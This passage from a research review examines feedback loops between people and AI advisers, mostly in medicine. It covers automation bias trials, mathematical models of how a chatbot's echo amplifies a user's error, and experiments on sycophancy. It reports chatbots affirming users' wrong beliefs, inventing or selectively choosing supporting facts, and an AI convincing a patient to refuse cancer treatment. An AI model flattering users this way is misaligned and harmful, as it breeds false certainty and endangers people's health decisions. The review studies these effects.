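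Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed set also lowered the share of cases in which the physician's leading diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%. Half of the recommendations in that set were sound, so performance probably fell more on the cases with flawed recommendations than these averages suggest.

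Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. The others would have reduced the measured effect. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering flawed advice, which is closer to ordinary practice than requiring everyone to read it.

However, the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference may reflect both sound advice raising one group's scores and wrong advice lowering the other's. Strictly, the trial therefore falls short of the advice test. Sánchez also points out that because every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped. It shows only that 20 hours of training were not enough to remove the effect.

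In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect AI support reduced accuracy significantly below the level without AI. Correct support increased the likelihood of an accurate decision about tenfold.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in its advice for three of six cases. All 72 physicians had been trained in using AI and could consult this advice. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, produced by three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Some of those without them had evidently accepted errors that a simple warning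 could have exposed. The researchers wrote these errors, and a newer model might rarely make them unaided. That does not remove the problem, because a physician who reads an error cannot tell how rare it is.

Patients have less knowledge to help them catch a mistake. Digital Health Insights describes research in which people without medical training tended to seek unnecessary care or choose unsafe treatments based on wrong AI answers. But such studies often ask people what they would do, and people who say they would call an ambulance may still wait until morning.

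### Errors that outlast the advice

Wrong advice can keep affecting people's decisions after they stop receiving it. Vicente and Matute found this in three experiments with volunteers. A later study, *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025), tested 86 first- and third-year medical students. The students looked at simulated tissue samples and judged whether each came from a patient with "Lindsay syndrome", an invented disease. Each sample had 2,500 cells in two colours. The patient had the disease if one colour was in the majority, and did not if the other was. All the students practised this rule before they began.

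In the first phase, 43 students classified 60 samples alone, while the other 43 saw the word "positive" or "negative" above each sample. This advice came from a simulated AI that was right for 50 samples and wrong for ten. All ten errors were on samples with a 40/60 split in which one particular colour had the majority, and the AI was wrong on every such sample. In the second phase, both groups classified 25 new samples without advice. The students who had worked with the AI made more errors on the 40/60 samples in both phases.

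The students may have made errors in the second phase because they had learned from the AI's answers to treat a narrow majority of one colour as a majority of the other. They received no feedback that would have corrected this impression. Obedience cannot explain the errors, because the students had no advice in that phase. Forgetting an obscure fact cannot explain them either, because the rule was explicit and the students could see the colours.

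Feedback is also slow or absent in much of medicine, as when a misdiagnosed patient does not come back. But some clinicians get quick and clear feedback, and they might lose an acquired error much sooner than these students. The second phase immediately followed the first, so the study does not show whether the error would have lasted a week. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* used the same kind of task and found that a warning reduced the carry-over.

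Clinicians could also lose a skill without learning a specific error. Sánchez discusses a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who had begun using software that marks possible growths during colonoscopy. In procedures without the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% during the three months after. Patients may have differed between the two periods, so the software may not have caused the drop. If it did, the endoscopists would need to practice searching carefully, rather than unlearn a false pattern as the students would.

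The AI's answers were fixed, so the students' errors could not affect them. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, however, people's judgements also shaped the AI.

### Rejecting sound advice

Some clinicians reject advice that would have corrected them, a tendency called algorithm aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes it as the opposite of automation bias. Passerini and colleagues note that such distrust can interrupt a vicious circle. But it can also leave an error uncorrected. If the man with chest pressure distrusts chatbots, he may ignore one that tells him to call an ambulance.

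In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors used image-analysis software to assess Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis. Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the software supported it, and less likely to correct a wrong one with the software's help.

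Rejecting advice from good software can be harmful, as a study of ear images shows. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians gave a first diagnosis, saw the software's recommendation and then decided again. Their first diagnosis differed from the recommendation in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

| Clinician's response to the disagreement | Assessments | Final diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis wrong |
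|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 395 | 379 (95.9%) | 16 |
| Rejected the recommendation | 104 | 33 (31.7%) | 71 |

Clinicians made far more wrong diagnoses after rejecting the software's recommendation than after accepting it, although the software may also have been wrong in some of the 71 cases. Professors rejected about a third of the conflicting recommendations and were right in only 42.3% of those cases. Junior residents rejected about a fifth, and the published figures imply that they were right in 8 of 48 cases. Experience seems to have made clinicians more likely to reject recommendations and better at choosing which ones to reject.

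Not every change from a correct to a wrong diagnosis in the study can be counted as harm from wrong advice. Clinicians made 46 such changes, 33 of them after the software had recommended the same correct diagnosis. The experts in the Barrett's study also moved away from correct answers that the software had supported. Distrust might explain this, but so might ordinary inconsistency, because people who look at the same image twice do not always reach the same conclusion.

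More trust in the advice would have helped these clinicians but harmed the radiologists in the mammography experiment, where the advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. How often people accept advice is therefore a poor measure of how well they use it. A better measure is how much more often they accept good advice than bad.

### Whether explanations help

A model's explanation gives the user something to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, examined this with 101 US radiologists, 20 cases and unaltered advice from GPT-4. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. A fourth group had no advice.

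When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same wrong answer in 25.0% to 30.6% of assessments, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. With step-by-step reasoning, the figure was 30.4%. With a list of possible diagnoses, they gave the wrong diagnosis listed first in 63.3% to 80.0% of assessments. This result is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. A list may make readers think the model has already considered the alternatives, and so make them less inclined to do so themselves.

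The comparison is based on very few cases, because GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it gave a list, five when it gave a single diagnosis and four when it gave step-by-step reasoning. The cases it got wrong were not all the same across the three formats. In some misleading cases, radiologists may also have reached the same wrong answer without help, which would count as following the advice.

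In a smaller study with another language model, ChatGPT-o1, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not help when the model had missed the correct disease. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 physicians to diagnose five cases each, first alone, then with the model's ten most likely diagnoses, and finally with its reasoning as well. When the correct disease was missing from the list, physicians were much less likely to improve on their first answer (odds ratio for no improvement 45.9), and adding the reasoning did not reduce this effect (54.2). The confidence intervals run from about 6 to several thousand, so the size of the effect is unknown. The researchers also counted unchanged answers together with worse ones, so the result partly reflects lists that merely failed to help. Because the reasoning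 came from the same model that had missed the disease, it would have supported the ten listed diagnoses and given physicians little reason to consider others.

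## The mathematics of when a loop corrects, preserves or amplifies an error

Whether a loop shrinks, preserves or enlarges an error depends on how strongly the model echoes the user, how far the user moves towards the model's advice, and how much other information reaches the user.

### A simple illustration

This illustration uses invented numbers. The man with chest pressure believes he can wait one hour longer than is safe, so his error, e, is 1. He asks a model how long he can wait, and its answer contains an error m:

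m = g·e + b

The echo, g, is the share of his error that the model returns to him. The model's own error, b, is the one it would make in reply to a neutral question. He then moves a fraction w of the way from his own estimate to the model's:

new e = e + w(m − e) = [1 − w(1 − g)]·e + w·b

An input test measures g. The fraction w is the weight of advice, which averaged about 0.5 among the pathology experts who used image-analysis software. The expression in square brackets is the multiplier, the share of his old error that he carries into the next exchange. If g is below 1 and he gives the advice some weight, the multiplier is also below 1. Repeated exchanges then bring him to a resting point, where the advice matches what he already believes:

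resting point = b ÷ (1 − g)

Suppose g is 0.6, b is 1 and w is 0.5, which makes the multiplier 0.8. The model's first answer is 1.6 hours too long, and he moves halfway towards it, which raises his error from 1 hour to 1.3. Its next answer is 1.78 hours too long, and his error rises to 1.54. His error keeps rising towards 2.5 hours in ever smaller steps. If the model had the same error of its own but didn't echo his, he would have stayed at 1 hour, so the echo accounts for the other 1.5 hours.

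The resting point does not depend on w or on his starting error, so giving the advice less weight only slows the drift. A man who began with no error would also drift towards 2.5 hours, and one who began at 4 would come down towards it. The same model can therefore amplify one user's error and reduce another's.

The table follows a starting error of 1, with w at 0.5.

| Echo (g) | Model's own error (b) | After 1 exchange | After 2 | After 10 | In the long run |
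|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.11 | Disappears |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 2.34 | Approaches 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Stays at 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 6.00 | Grows by 0.5 per exchange |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 2.59 | Grows faster and faster |

An echo above 1 means that the model's answer exaggerates the user's bias. For example, a man who hopes to wait one extra hour might read that he can safely wait even longer.

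So far, only the model has influenced him. Suppose that during each exchange he would lose 30% of his error anyway, because the pain gets worse or his wife objects. If c stands for this share, the multiplier becomes 1 − w(1 − g) − c. In the worked example, the model's push and this outside correction cancel out, so the loop maintains his error at exactly 1. Without the model, his error would have fallen from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49 and eventually to zero. The same outside correction would stop the runaway case in the last row by lowering its multiplier from 1.1 to 0.8.

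### What a model's agreement is worth

The illustration leaves open how much weight the man should give the advice. If a model agrees with him, its agreement is evidence only to the extent that it agrees more often with right beliefs than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives:

new odds = old odds × (how often it agrees with right beliefs ÷ how often it agrees with wrong ones)

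In the simulation by Zuo and colleagues, GPT-3.5 endorsed the biased patient's wrong diagnosis in about 61% of consultations. The simulation included no patients with a right belief, so the rate at which GPT-3.5 would endorse one has to be assumed. It might be 64%, which is how often GPT-3.5 was right with an unbiased patient.

A patient who is 30% sure of a diagnosis puts the odds at 3 to 7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 64/61 gives odds of 0.45, so GPT-3.5's agreement should raise the patient's confidence only to 31%.

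A patient who thinks the model judges independently would reach a very different answer. An independent model with 64% accuracy is wrong 36% of the time, so if its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it endorses each one 12% of the time. The patient would multiply the odds by 64/12 and become 70% sure. The gap between the two answers is much smaller for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which followed its simulated patients less.

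| Model | Patient's assumption | Agrees with a right belief | Agrees with a wrong belief | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | It echoes patients as it did in the test | 64% | 61% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | It judges independently | 64% | 12% | 70% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | It echoes patients as it did in the test | 73% | 16% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | It judges independently | 73% | 9% | 77% |

The calculation for GPT-3.5 rests on these assumptions:

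- **Right beliefs get 64% agreement.** A model that defers to patients might agree with right beliefs more often. Even if it always did, its agreement should raise the patient's confidence only to 41%.
- **An independent model spreads its errors evenly.** If the patient's option, the most plausible of the three, attracted all of them, independent agreement would justify 43% confidence instead of 70%.
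- **The patient's 30% is accurate.** Among 100 such patients, 30 have the right diagnosis, and the other 70 have mistakes like those in the study.
- **An unsure patient has the same effect as a convinced one.** A model might defer less to someone who is only 30% sure, and its agreement would then be worth more.
- **Agreement means choosing the patient's diagnosis from four options.** A model that answers in its own words could agree partly, or suggest something else.

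*The Patient Is Always Right?* provides a check on the first assumption, because some of its simulated patients argued for the correct diagnosis. On exam cases, its figures imply that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in these conversations rose from 28.9% before the patient argued to about 69% by the end, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 60.3% to about 52%. The researchers suspect that some of the scripted patients kept objecting even when the model already agreed with them. A model can therefore agree with a user's correct belief more or less often than its ordinary accuracy suggests.

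The study also compared how often models adopted right and wrong beliefs that they had not started with. Gemma-3-27B adopted the correct diagnosis only 1.4 percentage points more often than a plausible wrong one, and for Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 4.9 points. A patient who persuades either model therefore gains almost no evidence that their view is correct. Claude Sonnet 5's final diagnosis depended much less on the patient. It was correct in 48.9% of conversations when the patient argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, compared with 52% when the patient was right.

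Overestimating the value of agreement matters more when the patient asks again. A patient who treats each agreement from GPT-3.5 as new and independent would go from 30% to 70%, then to 92%, then to more than 98%. If the model is only repeating itself, the second and third answers should change nothing. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that a report adds no evidence if it only relays an earlier observation, however often it is repeated. The paper cites earlier research in which people tended to neglect such connections between reports.

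Models can also mistake repetition for new evidence. Huang and colleagues trained two small models to estimate probabilities from invented reports, each labelled as a new observation or a relay of an old one. After eight relays, the models' estimates had moved by about one unit of log-odds, enough to turn 30% into 54%, although the relays contained nothing new. A patient and a model could therefore both count the same opinion several times, each taking the other's repetition as support.

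### How a rational user can become certain of a falsehood

A user who reasons perfectly can still be misled by a wrong picture of the chatbot. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who is unsure which of two answers is true. Their example is whether vaccines are safe, but the man with chest pressure could be choosing between reflux and a heart attack. Each round of conversation has four steps:

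1. The user voices an opinion, with a probability that matches the user's current belief. A man who is 70% sure of reflux says "reflux" 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With a probability called the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
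4. The user applies Bayes' rule to the report, in the belief that the chatbot is impartial.

The user starts at 50%, and each report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 60/40, or 1.5. Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point in 100 rounds. The user reaches that level when reports for the false answer outnumber reports against it by 12. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1.

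An impartial chatbot rarely causes such false certainty, because that would require a long run of misleading facts. The settings imply a probability of at most 0.8%. The rate was significantly higher when the chatbot was sycophantic one time in ten, and it rose to 50% when the chatbot was always sycophantic.

The figure is 50% because a fully sycophantic chatbot's replies don't depend on the facts. If the man happens to say "reflux" first, the chatbot supports reflux and his confidence in it rises to 60%. He is then more likely to say "reflux" again and get more support for it. The same would happen with "heart" if he said that first. He may still voice the other opinion next, so with these settings the first one wins about three times in four. Since the exchange doesn't favour the true answer, half of the users become certain of it and half become certain of the false one. *A Rational Analysis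 of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes a similar danger, that a model's affirmation "can manufacture certainty where there should be doubt".

The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every rate above zero. Random inventions push a user's opinion in both directions, whereas each sycophantic answer makes another in the same direction more likely.

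### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts reduced the number of spirals but did not end them, because the chatbot could still choose which fact to report. When the man says "reflux", an impartial chatbot reports a fact that favours reflux 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot can do so whenever at least one of its two facts favours reflux, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When he says "heart", it can report a fact that supports him 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²).

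With these percentages, the reports favour the truth on average while he is less than about 71% sure of reflux. Above that level, he says "reflux" so often that they favour reflux. Most users learn the truth, but an early run of misleading facts can push some past that level. If the conversation went on indefinitely, about 15% of users would become certain of the false answer. A real model has far more than two facts to choose from. With five, it could truthfully support a false opinion 92% of the time.

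Warning users helped much more. A forewarned user in the simulation knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and uses its answers to estimate how often it is. If it agrees both when he blames reflux and when he blames his heart, he learns to discount its answers. The marketing news site PPC Land notes that the chart for forewarned users has a scale that ends at 1.5%, compared with 60% for users who trust the chatbot.

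Probability theory explains this improvement. If a user starts at 50% and correctly allows for how the chatbot chooses its reports, they can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates they considered possible. Some rates can still do more harm than others. At sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. It became less common from 0.6 upwards, where the flattery was easy to detect.

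When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, false certainty was still significantly more common at sycophancy rates of 0.2 and above than with an impartial chatbot. The truthful chatbot misled forewarned users more often than the one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

Forewarned users who detected a very sycophantic chatbot stayed close to 50%, since they had no reliable source. In an emergency this would be a good result, because a 50% chance of a heart attack is ample reason to call an ambulance. But a patient can decide to stay at home when he is less than 99% sure. If the man would stay at home once he was 90% sure of reflux, he would need only six more reports for reflux than against it, and even an impartial chatbot could bring him to that point almost 9% of the time.

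### Symptoms, tests and other people

The simulated user learns about the world only through the chatbot, whereas a patient's symptoms can change and a doctor can order a test. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, extend the work of Chandra and colleagues to include outside evidence. They track a belief H on the logarithmic scale of odds, where 0 means 50% and positive values favour the false answer. In the simplest version, without outside evidence, it changes at this rate:

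rate of change = a·H − 2r·sinh(H)

The loop gain, a, is the strength of the model's echo multiplied by the user's susceptibility to flattery, so the loop disappears if either is zero. The value r measures how readily the user returns to doubt. The function sinh(H) is almost equal to H when H is small and grows much faster when H is large. A slight false belief therefore fades if a is less than 2r. If a is greater than 2r, the belief grows until the pull towards doubt matches the push from the loop. With r at 0.5, the user settles at about 84% confidence in the false answer when a is 1.5, and at about 90% when a is 2.

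Steady outside evidence for the truth subtracts a fixed amount from the rate of change. If that amount is large enough, the false belief is no longer stable and the user returns to the truth. The threshold is 0.33 when a is 1.5 and 0.90 when a is 2, so making the loop a third stronger nearly triples the evidence needed to correct the user. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit their equation to real conversations, so these numbers are not estimates for patients.

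*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proves that groups also have a threshold. When people and an AI learn from each other's beliefs, they become locked into a confident false belief if their mutual trust is high enough. In a group of about a hundred, this happens if the people and the AI discount each other's reported beliefs by less than a factor of ten. The proof leaves out fact-checking and other independent information, and the paper describes their interaction with the loop as an open question.

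In medicine, one piece of independent information can outweigh a long conversation. If a blood test were positive in 90% of people with a heart attack and 2% of people with reflux, a positive result would multiply the odds of a heart attack by 45. A man who was 99% sure of reflux should then be only 69% sure. It would take more than nine of the chatbot's reports to move him that far.

Many medical conversations are also far shorter than 100 rounds. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a Chinese hospital that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before an outpatient appointment. The logs contain 1,192 exchanges from 956 visits, or about 1.2 per visit. In the simulation, no user could become 99% sure of anything in so few rounds, but a single answer can change what a patient does next.

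The chatbot's advice in this experiment also led patients towards outside evidence. Patients mentioned diagnostic tests in 8.5% of the exchanges, but the chatbot mentioned them in 58.2% of its replies and nearly always recommended them without any caution. In the simple illustration, this tendency is mainly part of the model's own bias, b, rather than its echo, g. Access to the chatbot increased the share of visits that included a test by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%. Some of those tests may have been unnecessary, but each gave the doctor information that did not come from the patient or the chatbot.

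However, everyone in the experiment had already booked an appointment, whereas the man with chest pressure has not and may never reach a doctor who could order a test. Patients with access to the chatbot also reported less intention to follow their doctor's advice, which could weaken the doctor's correction. This result is uncertain because only 13% of patients answered the survey.

Someone with a long illness may consult a chatbot for months, which gives a loop more time to develop. The influence of delusional messages accumulates when each one arrives before the effect of the last has faded, so frequent messages are riskier than occasional ones. *The Dynamics of Delusion* estimates that the effect of a chatbot's delusional message on the person halves in less than one of the person's turns, and that the effect of the person's own delusional message on what they write later halves in about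 2.4 turns. These estimates come from people with delusions, and nobody has made similar ones for patients who ask about symptoms.

The simple illustration also treats outside correction, c, as fixed, but a patient's belief can reduce it. The surer the man is that he has reflux, the less likely he is to go to a hospital, where a blood test could prove him wrong. Patients who see doctors may still not accept what they are told. *The Patient Is Always Right?* describes the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. In 2025 an AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study that the AI cited, and both contradicted the AI. Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late to save him. A single case cannot show what he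 would have decided without the AI, but in the equation of Ghosh and colleagues, evidence cannot break the loop if the patient gives it no weight.

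## Experiments in which the influence runs both ways

Only experiments can show whether people and machines react to each other in the ways that equations assume. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main one, an AI acquired a slight bias from people, amplified it, and passed it on to other people. The participants judged faces, moving dots and photographs, and none of the tasks was medical.

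### A slight bias in judging faces

Fifty people each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on new groups of faces. Fifty new participants then did the same task, but after answering for each group, they saw the network's answer and could change their own.

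For comparison, the researchers built a chain of people only. Another 50 participants studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces, and a further 50 received those judgements as advice. The table shows how often each group, or the network, chose "more sad". An unbiased judge would choose it 50% of the time.

| Stage | Chain with the network | Chain of people only |
|---|---|---|
| First participants | 53.1% | 53.1% |
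| Network or people who learned from them | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New participants before any advice | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New participants while receiving advice | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The bias of the people advised by the network grew from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the network's answers for the same faces, so they had acquired its tendency rather than copied its answers. In the human chain, advice had no significant effect on the last group's bias.

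The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers, it was 96% accurate and almost unbiased. When they changed 3% of the correct answers to "more sad", it reproduced a bias of three percentage points. But when they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. Random answers contain no information about the faces, so the best way to predict them is to always choose the more common one. The real participants were right 63% of the time, so their answers contained some information about the faces and a lot of noise.

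Medical records are noisy too, since two nurses may grade the same patient differently. A model trained on them could exaggerate a small bias in the same way. However, the Bordeaux triage research could not show whether its models exaggerated the nurses' bias or only copied it.

### What people believe about their adviser

The new participants may have followed the network because its answers were more consistently biased than a person's, or because they trusted an AI more. To separate these explanations, Glickman and Sharot recruited two more groups of 50 and mislabeled the source of the answers they saw. One group saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, while the other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

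| Real source of the advice | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in the first and last blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% and 61.4% |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 50.5% and 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% and 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No significant change |

The label mattered most for immediate decisions, where people were two to three times as likely to defer to an adviser they believed was an AI. Both the label and the content of the advice contributed to the bias that built up over time.

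This preference for machines may not extend to other kinds of advice. The Decoder reports an experiment on personal conflicts in which participants learned whether a flattering response came from a person or an AI, and knowing that it came from an AI did not protect them from its influence. In the experiment that Sánchez reviewed, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when it came from an expert as when it came from an AI. People may believe that a computer is better than they are at averaging twelve faces in half a second, but not at judging a quarrel or making a diagnosis.

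### Accurate advice and unnoticed influence

The same process can also reduce errors. In a second task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. They worked in turn with three simple programs: one that was always right, one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one that made random errors. Participants' average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points with the biased program, and their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with the accurate one. When new groups of 50 worked longer with a single program, the effects were larger and increased over time.

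Participants reported that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had changed their judgements by the same amount. The German trainee who felt inspired but not persuaded by a language model may have been right, but such impressions are weak evidence that a clinician has resisted bad advice.

Only the third task used generative AI. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of these images for 1.5 seconds at a time, and then chose again. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% of the time afterward. Among participants who saw abstract patterns instead, the figures were 28.4% and 27.3%.

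In the tasks with dots and photographs, the influence ran only from the AI to the participants. In the face experiment, it ran both ways, but the people who influenced the network were not the people it influenced. Nobody retrained the network on the answers of participants who acquired its bias, so they could not affect its later advice. The experiment therefore resembles one pass along the records route. Another pass might have increased the bias further or let it level off. The participants' bias is unlikely to have grown without the AI, because people who judged the faces without advice became less biased with practice.

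### Evidence chosen to fit the question

In a conversation, the same person can influence the AI and be influenced by it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths argue that this can create false certainty even in a user who has no confirmation bias. The user in their argument, like the simulated user of Chandra and colleagues, reasons correctly from evidence but misunderstands how the chatbot selects it.

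Suppose 100 people have the same symptoms, and each thinks there is a 70% chance of reflux and a 30% chance of a heart problem. If they choose their questions in proportion to these beliefs, 70 will ask about reflux and 30 about the heart. The chatbot answers each person with examples of similar patients who had the condition they asked about. If people treat these examples as a fair sample of similar patients, then after enough examples, 70 will be almost certain of reflux and 30 almost certain of a heart problem. The average belief in reflux is still 70%. The group has learned nothing about which condition they have, because the same would happen in either case.

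Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people, who saw the number sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most people first think of something narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last". The sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules and seems to confirm the narrow one, while 2-8-14 would refute it. Over three rounds, participants stated their rule and how sure they were of it, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the next sequence.

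| How the chatbot chose the next sequence | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from a fixed list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had the same effects as one instructed to confirm whatever the participant believed. Of the participants who used a fifth version, instructed to praise them enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule. Examples that fitted the participant's own idea were therefore enough to cause the harm, even without flattery.

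This experiment is a stronger test than most because participants' beliefs could not affect the sequences on the random list. Comparing that list with the ordinary chatbot therefore isolates the effect of letting beliefs shape the evidence. More people dropped out of the random version before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming version), but this is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in success.

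The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it does not meet the second half of the loop test. In the original puzzle, published by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960, people propose their own sequences and overwhelmingly choose ones that fit their current rule. Without a chatbot, the participants might have done just as badly. In that case, the chatbot maintained an error they would have made anyway, while a less accommodating one could have corrected it.

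### Feeling sure of being right

Other experiments measured what people felt or intended after talking to an agreeable chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version that endorsed the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, and others to a version the researchers had modified not to. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The differences were larger, at about 2.0 and 1.5 points, in a separate experiment in which 804 people read a single response to an invented conflict.

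The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or discuss that person's point of view. Similarly, the chatbot in the reflux conversation never mentioned the heart. Participants also rated the sycophantic version's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If patients react the same way, those with the firmest mistaken beliefs might return most often to the chatbots that confirm those beliefs.

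*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Batista and Griffiths, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and made them more likely to rate themselves as better than average. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the team's warning that a preference for such chatbots may create "echo chambers".

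An agreeable chatbot can do harm by leaving in place a mistake that another chatbot would have corrected, even if it makes no one more certain. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices took a quiz before and after using a chatbot to solve problems. The less sycophantic of two chatbots turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. This comparison does not show that the more sycophantic chatbot was worse than no chatbot at all.

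### Sycophantic advice that reduced disagreement

Comparing chatbot users with people who use no chatbot can reverse a study's conclusion. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with an anti-sycophantic one, and so did not measure the effect of using AI versus not using it. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that in the political experiments, standard models did not affect attitudes, and only models made more explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic sometimes did.

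Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with about 1,500 US adults and 30 tasks, such as dividing money, forecasting a company's earnings and estimating a tax bill. Each participant did ten of the tasks. They said which way they were leaning, then decided, either without a chat or after talking to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes. If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, a chat should widen the gap between people with opposite leanings.

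The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size without a chat. It also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more agreeable, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap was about the same as without a chat.

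Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had wrongly predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. The gap can narrow in the simple illustration of a loop, because an echo below 1 returns only part of the user's error. A chatbot that mostly agrees may still mention a fact or a counterargument that the user had not considered. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who are used to sycophancy discount it, and they found that the gap narrowed less among people who used AI less than once a week.

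The participants rated the more agreeable version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with the preference Cheng and colleagues found, because their alternative was a chatbot less sycophantic than commercial models. Users may like the amount of agreement they already get and dislike an obvious increase.

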